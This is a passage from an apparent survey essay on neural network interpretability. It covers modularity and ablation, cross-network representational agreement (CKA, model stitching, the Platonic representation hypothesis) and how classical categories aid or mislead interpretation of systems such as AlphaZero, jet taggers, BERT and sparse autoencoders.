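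Backups may explain only some of this compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a circuit that completes sentences with the right person's name. When researchers removed its main attention heads, a backup head became active, but heads that normally work against the answer also had less effect. In either case, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the removed part was doing little.

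### What partial modules allow

Partial modules can still be useful. Clusters can help researchers choose which groups of neurons to examine, and someone could disable most of Mistral-7B's ability to use Chinese while leaving its English almost intact. The side effects of removing a module are harder to predict. In all three of Armstrong and colleagues' models, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did.

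Replacing a module is harder than removing it, because two networks with identical outputs may divide the work differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output, 6x, as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1. But if the second network's first step replaced the first network's, the result would be 18x. Sanyal (2025), in *Modular Jets for Supervised Pipelines*, proves that for linear systems with two modules, matching outputs can never reveal how the work is divided. Under mild conditions, measuring how the intermediate result responds to small changes in the input can reveal it. An engineer would therefore have to measure what passes between the parts of each network before swapping any.

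Designers can also encourage separate modules to form during training. *EMO* (2026) describes a language model whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. During training, the researchers restricted all the words in a document to a shared pool of experts. The full model performed as well as a standard model of this kind, and selected groups containing only a small fraction of the experts still worked well on their own. These groups correspond to subject areas rather than to stages such as tagging and parsing.

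A researcher still can't check one part of an ordinary network and trust the whole. In Csordás and colleagues' double-addition networks, someone could fully verify the weights that compute a + b and learn nothing about whether c + d was right. In a pipeline with one shared adder, checking the adder once would cover both sums. The engineer would still have to test how the parts work together, but would know that no other route led from the input to the answer.

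## Why different networks might arrive at the same intermediate representations

If separately trained networks keep arriving at the same intermediate representations, a researcher who understands one of them already understands much of the others. The cause of the agreement also affects whether we should expect networks to rediscover the old pipeline stages. Engineers designed those stages for the same kinds of photographs, recordings and sentences that networks now learn from, so if something in the data or the task leads every network to the same features, it may have led the engineers to them as well. If the networks agree because they share a design or were trained on the same files, there is much less reason to expect the old stages.

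There are four main explanations, and several can be true of the same feature. They differ in what should make the shared features disappear:

| Explanation | Shared features should survive | Shared features should change or disappear with |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in natural data | A new task or network design | Data without that structure |
| Needs of the task | A new design, or new examples of the same task | A task that doesn't need them |
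| Network architecture | Scrambled data, or no training at all | A new design |
| Shared training sets and objectives | A new design | A separately collected training set, or a different objective |

### Edge filters without a task

Edge filters are the best case for the data explanation. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained them with no labels and nothing to recognise. They treated each small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ_i:

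I(x, y) = Σ a_i × φ_i(x, y), over all patterns i

The patterns stay the same for every patch, while the weights a_i change. Their program adjusted both to make this cost as small as possible:

E = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × Σ S(a_i / σ)

Here λ and σ are constants, and S is a penalty such as log(1 + x²), which favours describing each patch with few patterns. For example, two scaled weights of 1 give a total penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single scaled weight of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, gives log 3 = 1.10.

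A program learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenes. The patterns started out random, and the vast majority turned into short edges or stripes, each at one place, angle and scale. They resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly, and the edge filters in AlexNet's first layer.

Whether the method learns edge filters depends on the data. When Olshausen and Field used artificial images made of scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used images made of stripes that covered the whole patch, it learned the stripes. Natural images also don't produce edge filters under every method. Principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation, gave patterns spread over the whole patch. These looked the same as the patterns it gave for images with randomised phases,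 which keep the same amount of contrast at each scale but lose their edges.

Learning edge filters therefore requires both images with edges and a preference for using few patterns at a time. That preference is an objective, though not a task, and the loss of an ordinary classifier has no explicit term for it. The result also covers only the first stage of vision, and Olshausen and Field left open whether similar principles could explain the more complex responses of later stages.

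### Quantities that any good solution needs

Some tasks require a particular distinction. Any network that reliably chooses between "avoid" and "avoids" has to separate singular from plural subjects somewhere before its output. But this guarantees very little about stages, since the distinction might appear only near the end, or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

People easily overestimate what a task requires. BagNets classify photographs well without assembling objects from parts, which had seemed necessary, and networks can do modular addition without computing the ordinary sum. The claim that networks represent the same intermediate quantity because the task requires it is therefore most convincing when every good solution provably needs that quantity, or when very different networks all represent it.

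### Context that widens with depth

The way a network is wired can also produce an order of stages. Suppose each layer can combine a word's vector only with the vectors of the words directly before and after it, and the input is "The keys that she left in the car vanished". "Left" could be a verb or an adjective, and the word "she" just before it shows that it is a verb. To tell whether the subject of "vanished" is singular or plural, the network needs the word "keys", seven places back.

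| Layer | Words that can affect the vector for "left" | Words that can affect the vector for "vanished" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | vanished |
| 1 | she left in | car vanished |
| 3 | keys that she left in the car | in the car vanished |
| 7 | The whole sentence | keys that she left in the car vanished |

The information needed to tag "left" is available from layer 1. But changing "keys" to "key" doesn't affect the vector for "vanished" before layer 7, so until then a probe on that vector can't distinguish the two versions better than chance. Any network of this design that tags "left" correctly in its early layers will appear to do tagging first and long-distance grammar later, because training cannot make the link between "keys" and "vanished" available any earlier.

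Early layers of a convolutional network can combine only nearby inputs, but a transformer's first layer can connect distant words, so a limit on distance can't explain the order of tasks in BERT. A weaker constraint might explain it, because attention in the first layer can use only the words and their positions. A link that depends on knowing which word is the verb may therefore have to be made in a later layer.

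Researchers can separate the effects of a network's design from those of learning with two controls. The simpler is to run the same probes on an untrained copy with random weights, where any order must come from the design or the input. In Sanghavi's vision transformer, the untrained copy showed more than half of the early rise in the boundary score, and that portion may not have required learning.

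The other control is to train the same design on data without the structure in question, such as sentences with their words in random order or images with randomised phases. Unlike a test with random weights, this can detect an order that would develop in training on almost any data. If tags still become readable before long links in a network trained on scrambled sentences, the order can't have come from English grammar. An order that appears only after training on real sentences is much better evidence of learned stages.

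### Measuring agreement between networks

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron is difficult, because a neuron in one may correspond to a mixture of many in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) instead compares how each network relates its inputs to one another. Both networks process the same n inputs, and their activations form two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The researchers subtract the average from every column. XXᵀ then gives the similarity, as a dot product, between every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second.

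Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares these two tables of similarities. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains it as the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 0 to 1. With ordinary dot products it equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Suppose two invented networks have one neuron each. The first outputs −1 for a cat, −1 for a dog and 2 for a car. If the second outputs 10, 10 and −20, CKA is 1, because both networks group the cat with the dog. If it instead outputs −2, 1 and 1, it groups the dog with the car, and CKA is 3² / (6 × 6) = 0.25.

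CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not unequal stretching of different directions. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that ignores every reversible linear change, as canonical correlation analysis does, can't tell representations apart once they have at least as many neurons as there are input examples. CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

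Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Early layers were also similar across networks trained on different datasets, but later layers weren't. We would expect this if edge features are useful for all natural photographs while later features depend more on the particular training set. Architecture also matters. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that the networks' representations clustered by architecture on each of three tasks. Shared objectives can also produce agreement, as when WavLM trains on targets from HuBERT.

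### Stitching two networks together

A high CKA score doesn't show that one network could use the other's activations. Model stitching tests this directly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the method, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. It joins the first k layers of network f to the remaining layers of network g through a small trained layer h:

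stitched network = f's layers 1 to k → h → g's layers after k

Only h is trained, and it is limited to a linear transformation plus a constant shift. If the stitched network performs well, g's later layers can evidently use f's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. They found early layers easier to exchange than later ones, which agrees with the CKA results.

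A successful stitch can be misleading, however. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of one small network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. The two representations should not have matched, because a late layer has already done processing that the receiving layers normally do. The researchers suspect that the stitch finds some other input that happens to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that a stitch trained on the final task can produce activations far outside the receiving network's normal range. As an alternative, it examines training the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's own activations.

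*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two kinds of measure by proving that the alignment of two networks' similarity tables limits how badly a stitch between them can perform. High alignment therefore predicts a good stitch, but the reverse isn't guaranteed.

### Features that recur across vision networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), one of the first studies of agreement between networks, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and tried to match neurons across them, one to one, then one to several, and finally group to group. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), they found that image classifiers reliably learned edge-like features in their early layers, while more meaningful features sometimes differed.

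Olah and colleagues extended the claim from edges to curves. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, including in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This suggests that curve detectors don't depend on one particular training set, though both sets consist of ordinary photographs. All these networks were convolutional, but researchers have since found curve detectors in a vision transformer too, so architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

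The group called its evidence anecdotal because it had looked at only a few early features and had not systematically compared the weights that produce them. It also warned that two neurons can respond similarly without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would agree on most photographs of dogs.

### Group arithmetic

In small mathematical tasks, researchers can compare whole algorithms and not just features. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another always gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to name the result of combining two elements, a and b, and describe the method they found in three steps:

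1. Turn a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score every candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the rotation method is a special case of the general matrix method. Two kinds of network learned some version of the general method on all seven groups tested. But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different ones. In 50 runs on the five-object task, networks most often learned two sets, though some learned more. The researchers conclude that networks share a family of algorithms but not the details, which they call weak universality.

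Even the shared family is disputed. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same rearrangement task and concluded that their networks break the problem down using smaller groups contained in the full one, which they regard as a different algorithm. Agreement has grown on modular addition, where *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that the supposedly different clock and pizza networks learn the same geometry.

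Group arithmetic is good evidence for the task explanation, because there is no natural data from which the networks could have copied the structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training leads to features of this kind in a simplified setting where the network sees every possible pair. But the network's design still has some influence, since transformers consistently learned fewer sets of matrices than simpler networks did in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments.

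### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make the broadest claim about agreement, proposing that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of the world, whether they learn from images, text or something else. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

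Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of n items, it finds the k most similar items in each network and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ (neighbours shared for item i) / k, over all items i

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than those that did poorly. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the images a vision model represented as similar. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

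Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives. Huh and colleagues accept that shared hardware and researchers' preference for humanlike systems may contribute too.

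They also give a mathematical argument about where the convergence would end. Some networks learn to tell things that occur close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the dot product of two items' vectors then becomes

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If the sea and a beach each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. Suppose that every sight had exactly one description and every description exactly one sight. The sea and the beach would then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

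In a test with colours, similarities learned from images and from text both roughly matched human judgements of which colours look alike. But the assumption that images and texts match one to one is unrealistic. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't expect systems built for one narrow purpose, such as following lanes, to converge.

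### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look similar by chance. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated representations rises as the representations get wider. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to produce a high match by chance.

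To correct for both effects, the group repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and found the best match each time. They took as their threshold τ a score that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured with neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or the distances.

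Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) exposed by adding more items. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very similar to it. With millions of pairs, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make, so the neighbours no longer overlap even though both matches are sensible.

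| | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Vision and language model, 1,024 pairs | 0.135 |
| Vision and language model, 15 million pairs | 0.008 |
| Two vision or two language models, 1 to 15 million items | 0.35 to 0.62 |

The low figure in the second row is still far above chance. Two models of the same kind kept much more of their agreement on the larger collections, so the measure alone can't explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items at every collection size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

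The group also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend. When it measured the models' ability by knowledge and reasoning tests, their similarity to vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued when the group used text prediction and common sense, as in the original study.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, questions Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and overall agreement. Neighbour overlap records only which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related, so the two measures differ in more than scale. To measure overall agreement without comparing distances between models, You and colleagues connected all the items in each model with the smallest total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement remained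 after the correction for chance and generally rose with model size, so convergence isn't limited to close neighbours.

A further test also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, and the trend weakened as this requirement became stricter. At the middle setting, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, after rescaling, receives less than a ten-thousandth of full credit. The flat trend at that setting therefore doesn't rule out convergence on approximate distances.

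Other critics dispute that the representations converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations align, but argues that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so they can't be converging to one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network's state occurs for dogs and also for dog-like patches of fur, correlations alone can't determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs or fur". Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't settle the question.

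### Agreement with the engineers' stages

Different networks can also learn the same features when no engineer put those features in a pipeline. InceptionV1's detectors for fine detail beside smooth texture recur in the same four vision networks as the curve detectors. Networks that do arithmetic can learn similar methods without needing the school method of adding and carrying. Small networks trained on different groups share methods based on waves and rotations, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) cites studies that found related features in large language models doing sums.

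The agreement between vision and language models has even less to do with the old pipeline stages, because it concerns which photographs and captions have similar content. A pipeline would normally work that out only after finding edges or parsing sentences. Two language models could agree on which captions are alike without either having computed a parse tree.

Researchers can test whether a network has rediscovered a pipeline stage by comparing its representations with the stage's output instead of with another network's representations. The comparisons of wav2vec 2.0 with mel features and of BERT with parse trees worked in roughly this way. For vision, researchers could calculate CKA between a network's early layers and SIFT descriptors of the same image patches. A high score, well above that of an untrained copy, would be evidence that the network had rediscovered the stage, even if no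 other network had learned the same representation.

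## What classical categories offer interpreters, and what they can hide

An old pipeline can help researchers interpret a network even if the network hasn't rebuilt it. Each stage gives them something specific to look for, and the field often already has labelled data for it, such as TIMIT's phone labels or sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. Engineers know how each stage tends to fail, so they can check whether a network fails in the same way. Experts in the field also share the old terms, so they can judge a claim about a network's activations even if they have never looked at any.

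Researchers who use classical categories risk finding only what they already have names for. Chess is a good case for comparing this risk with the benefits, because researchers have studied the program AlphaZero both with and without these categories.

### Chess terms in AlphaZero

Traditional chess programs judged a position with a hand-written formula, with separate terms for features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility and king safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead.

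In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the network for the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a traditional chess program, and for 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks. A program can calculate all of these for any position, so nobody had to label anything by hand. They trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 main layers, at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty made each probe rely on few neurons. For terms with a range of values, they scored each probe by r², the share of the term's variance that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

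Probes had difficulty reading Stockfish's total score from the network for the first 16,000 of 1,000,000 training steps. From step 64,000, they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts began to be readable around step 32,000. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so better in deeper layers, so the network apparently computes at least one move ahead before the search begins. By contrast, the balance of material and the overall level of threats were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information.

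The group also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result, v, from six Stockfish terms:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Each c is a term, each w is its fitted weight, b is a constant, and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. Material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. Control of space began to matter late, and only slightly. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights approached the piece values given in chess books.

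Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, without seeing these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. His account broadly agrees with the fitted weights, and the two can be compared only because both use the ordinary terms of chess.

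Some concepts stayed unreadable, especially ones about pawns. The penalty may be part of the reason, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe may need many neurons to track them.

The probe's largest errors on Stockfish's total score included 12 extreme cases where it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an unfinished exchange of pieces because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search doesn't, so its network has to account for the capture. The researchers could explain the mismatch because they knew what the old formula leaves out.

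They also divided each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. Some patterns in early layers corresponded to possible moves, but they could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

### Physical measurements in top-quark classifiers

Particle physics also has precisely defined classical categories. Collisions between protons produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often decays into two more quarks, so a top quark's jet often has three cores, called prongs. Most other jets have one. Physicists designed quantities to pick out top quarks, including the jet's mass and measures of how closely it resembles a jet with two or three prongs. Newer classifiers instead learn directly from the particles' energies and directions.

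Crovella, Gleyzer and colleagues, in *End-to-End Neural Networks for Top Quark Tagging Contain Hidden Representations*, found that a linear probe could read jet mass from a network that had never received it as an input. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer and probed it for a longer list of quantities:

| Quantity | Designed to detect | r² before the first attention layer | Best r² in later layers |
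|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | Heavy particles | 0.862 | 0.972 |
| C₂ | Two prongs | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| D₂ | Two prongs | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| N₃ | Three prongs | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| C₃ | Three prongs | 0.303 | 0.672 |

C₂ and D₂ score higher than N₃ and C₃, although one would expect the reverse for a top quark's jet, which has three prongs. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network has learned an easier task instead, detecting the two-pronged decay of the W.

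The first column of scores weakens that conclusion, because the two-prong quantities were already easier to read before the network had compared any particles. The later layers added 0.43 to the score for N₃ and 0.37 to C₃, but only 0.28 to C₂ and 0.21 to D₂. Four of the six most important attention heads also distinguished top-quark jets from other jets more by patterns of three particles than by pairs. Rai and Ganguly tested the heads by removing them, but did not change the jet quantities inside the network, so it is unclear whether the network uses any of those quantities.

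*What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) compares five classifiers of nearly equal ability, with scores from 0.9856 to 0.9869, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. Measures of how well a jet fits one, two or three prongs were each easy to read from all five networks. The ratios between these measures, which physicists designed to tell such jets apart, were much harder to read. The networks may therefore contain the measures without calculating the classical ratios, or they may encode the ratios in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

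Two further results are reasons not to treat one network's probe scores as typical. Three of the classifiers differed by only 0.0002 in performance, but their r² for the number of particles in a jet ranged from 0.827 to 0.971. The researchers also trained one design three times and removed the same group of channels from each copy. The copies performed almost identically before the removal, but their scores then fell by 0.22, 0.24 and 0.81. Even if the old categories describe one trained network well, another network of the same design may work differently.

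### What a match leaves out

The streetlight objection is that a probe can find only what somebody thought to label, and that once it succeeds, people may mistake the match for a full account of the network. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

The chess result, an r² above 0.75, means that a probe can recover most of the variation in Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. It doesn't mean that Stockfish's terms explain most of what AlphaZero does, because a network could hold everything a classical program calculates in a small part of its activations and use the rest for something nobody has identified.

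Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for what the familiar chess terms had missed. Their method had four main steps:

1. Collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, both from late in training, prefer different moves.
2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. Find a direction in the activations, using few neurons, that consistently separates the chosen line from the others.
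3. Keep a direction only if it is teachable. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the direction, and then tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Keep a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games can. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

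| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so these are gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. There was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts.

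Their comments better illustrate what a list of classical terms would miss. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance that would later make a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In another puzzle on the same concept, it prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The concept was related to familiar ones such as space and recapturing pieces, but no single term on Stockfish's list describes it. A different concept involved playing for space with less material. One grandmaster solved a puzzle on it before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards.

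### Neurons whose meaning depends on the dataset

Researchers can also avoid labels by looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on where the inputs come from. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer of the 12-layer BERT responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to ones about historical events, often with a date at the start, and among sentences from novels, to ones about people taking something out of a pocket or bag.

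Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons, and both found one in 80% of the sets. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions in the activations seemed just as meaningful, with patterns in 82% of sets, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random.

The researchers explain this mainly by how sentences are arranged in BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in novels differ from the furthest ones in Wikipedia. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions could have concluded that BERT has a neuron for song titles.

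### Sparse features and parts of speech

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the streetlight problem because they learn features without anyone choosing the categories. If the classical categories are natural units of a language model, some of these features should correspond to them. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using the 17 parts of speech in a standard English collection of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks.

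The researchers used an autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on a layer near the output of Llama 3 8B. For each part of speech, they used a probe to rank the features that best predicted it. They then kept only as many of the top-ranked features as were needed for 95% of the words in that category to activate at least one.

No part of speech reduced to a single feature of its own. The groups contained 498 features in all, and 12% of these belonged to more than one group. To measure how exclusive the groups were, the researchers calculated, for words of each part of speech,

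distinctiveness = how often its own group is active / sum of how often each of the 17 groups is active

A value of 1 would mean that nouns, for example, activate only the noun group, and 0.06 would mean that they activate all the groups equally. The average was 0.27, so a word typically activated its own group and two or three others. The overlap was often between related categories, such as adjectives and nouns.

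The next table shows how well classifiers could identify the part of speech from different inputs.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 498 selected features | 88% |
| Features chosen at random | 24% |
| Full activations of the same layer | 92% |
| Word vectors from before the first layer | 88% |
| Sparse features, with a random tag assigned to each word | 54% |

Bondielli and colleagues argue from the last row that the classifier did more than memorise words. That is fair, but the word vectors, which contain no context, did as well as the selected features. As with BERT, much of the success could therefore come from each word's usual part of speech. The small groups for categories like determiners may simply be features for individual words, since English has few determiners.

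The researchers also reintroduced labels by using the tags to choose the 498 features. Without the tags, someone would have had to recognise those features among more than 130,000. The study covered one model and one autoencoder, and did not test whether Llama uses the features.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that results like these come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong purpose. When researchers already know which concept they want, other methods usually work better. One evaluation they cite compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did not outperform ones that used the model's activations directly, which is unsurprising because the reconstruction loses information. In another evaluation, asking a model to mention a topic worked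 better than amplifying the corresponding feature.

On this argument, sparse features are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. A researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and the autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates to test. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

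Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has last-digit features for addition. An interpreter who expected the school method would have probed for a carried 1 instead, and could have missed these features.

But someone still has to work out what each feature means. The usual automatic method is to show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common. This relies on the same kind of evidence that was misleading for neuron 221, so a description based on one dataset may fail on another. Some features are also hard to describe, as many were in the middle layers of vision transformers.

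### New words for machine concepts

Describing a feature in ordinary words brings the old categories back. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as sentiment_M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea in ways nobody has yet worked out.

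They also want people to be able to use the new words with the model. In a demonstration, they left a language model's weights unchanged and learned vectors for a few invented words from examples of preferred answers. One of these words controlled the length of the answer when put in a prompt, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for answers the model itself rated highly, and helped the researchers see what kinds of answer those were.

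One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as we would find if we had no word for "house". In practice, description has often worked. Researchers studying image networks could use a few ordinary words to explain detectors for fine detail next to smooth texture, and the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through examples alone.

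A new name alone also explains nothing, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. If every group coined its own terms, researchers would lose the shared vocabulary that let them check the probes against Kramnik's judgement. A new word is therefore most useful where an old one would mislead. "Voicing" seems safe for WavLM, because the direction researchers found changes the sound as phoneticians would predict. "Sentiment" is riskier if the only evidence is a correlation on one set of reviews.

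### Practical safeguards

Researchers can keep the advantages of classical categories if they also measure what the categories miss. The most direct way is to predict the network's activations or outputs from the categories, as well as the reverse, and report the unexplained variance. Shen and colleagues did this for speech when they reconstructed activations from known features. In chess, the formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate from Stockfish's terms can be used the same way, because its errors measure how much of the estimate those terms fail to capture. The largest errors are worth examining individually, since they may have something in common, as the positions with a capturable queen did.

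It also helps to test for categories that nobody expects to find. Agarwal and colleagues probed for a particle's angle relative to the beam, which three of their five networks were built to disregard. Probes scored about zero on those three, and 0.15 and 0.29 on the other two. Good scores on all five would have been a reason to distrust the probes. Random directions served as a similar check in the BERT study, where they showed that a neuron's apparent meaning was no evidence that it was special. Categories from outside the old pipeline, such as an image feature's position on the patch grid, are useful too. Repeating the analysis across several datasets and training runs guards against being misled by results like neuron 221 and the three unequal copies of the jet classifier.

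The remaining safeguard is to predict what an intervention will do before trying it. Schut and colleagues did something close to this with strategic themes that chess players already recognise. When they moved AlphaZero's activations towards the direction for a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was larger for directions that had identified their theme more accurately. They did not report the same test for the new concepts. For a Stockfish term such as king safety, the fitted weights allow a more exact prediction because they indicate roughly how far AlphaZero's estimate should move when the term changes.

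These tests can also mislead. McGrath and colleagues warn that changed activations may not correspond to any real chess position, just as activations changed by amnesic probing may not correspond to any real sentence. They also note that chess concepts are entangled. For example, if moving a queen would expose its own king to check, no legal move can take the queen out of danger while leaving the king safe.

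Researchers also disagree about when a successful intervention is convincing. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that methods which search for a direction and swap its value between inputs can produce illusions of their own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations most people would accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.
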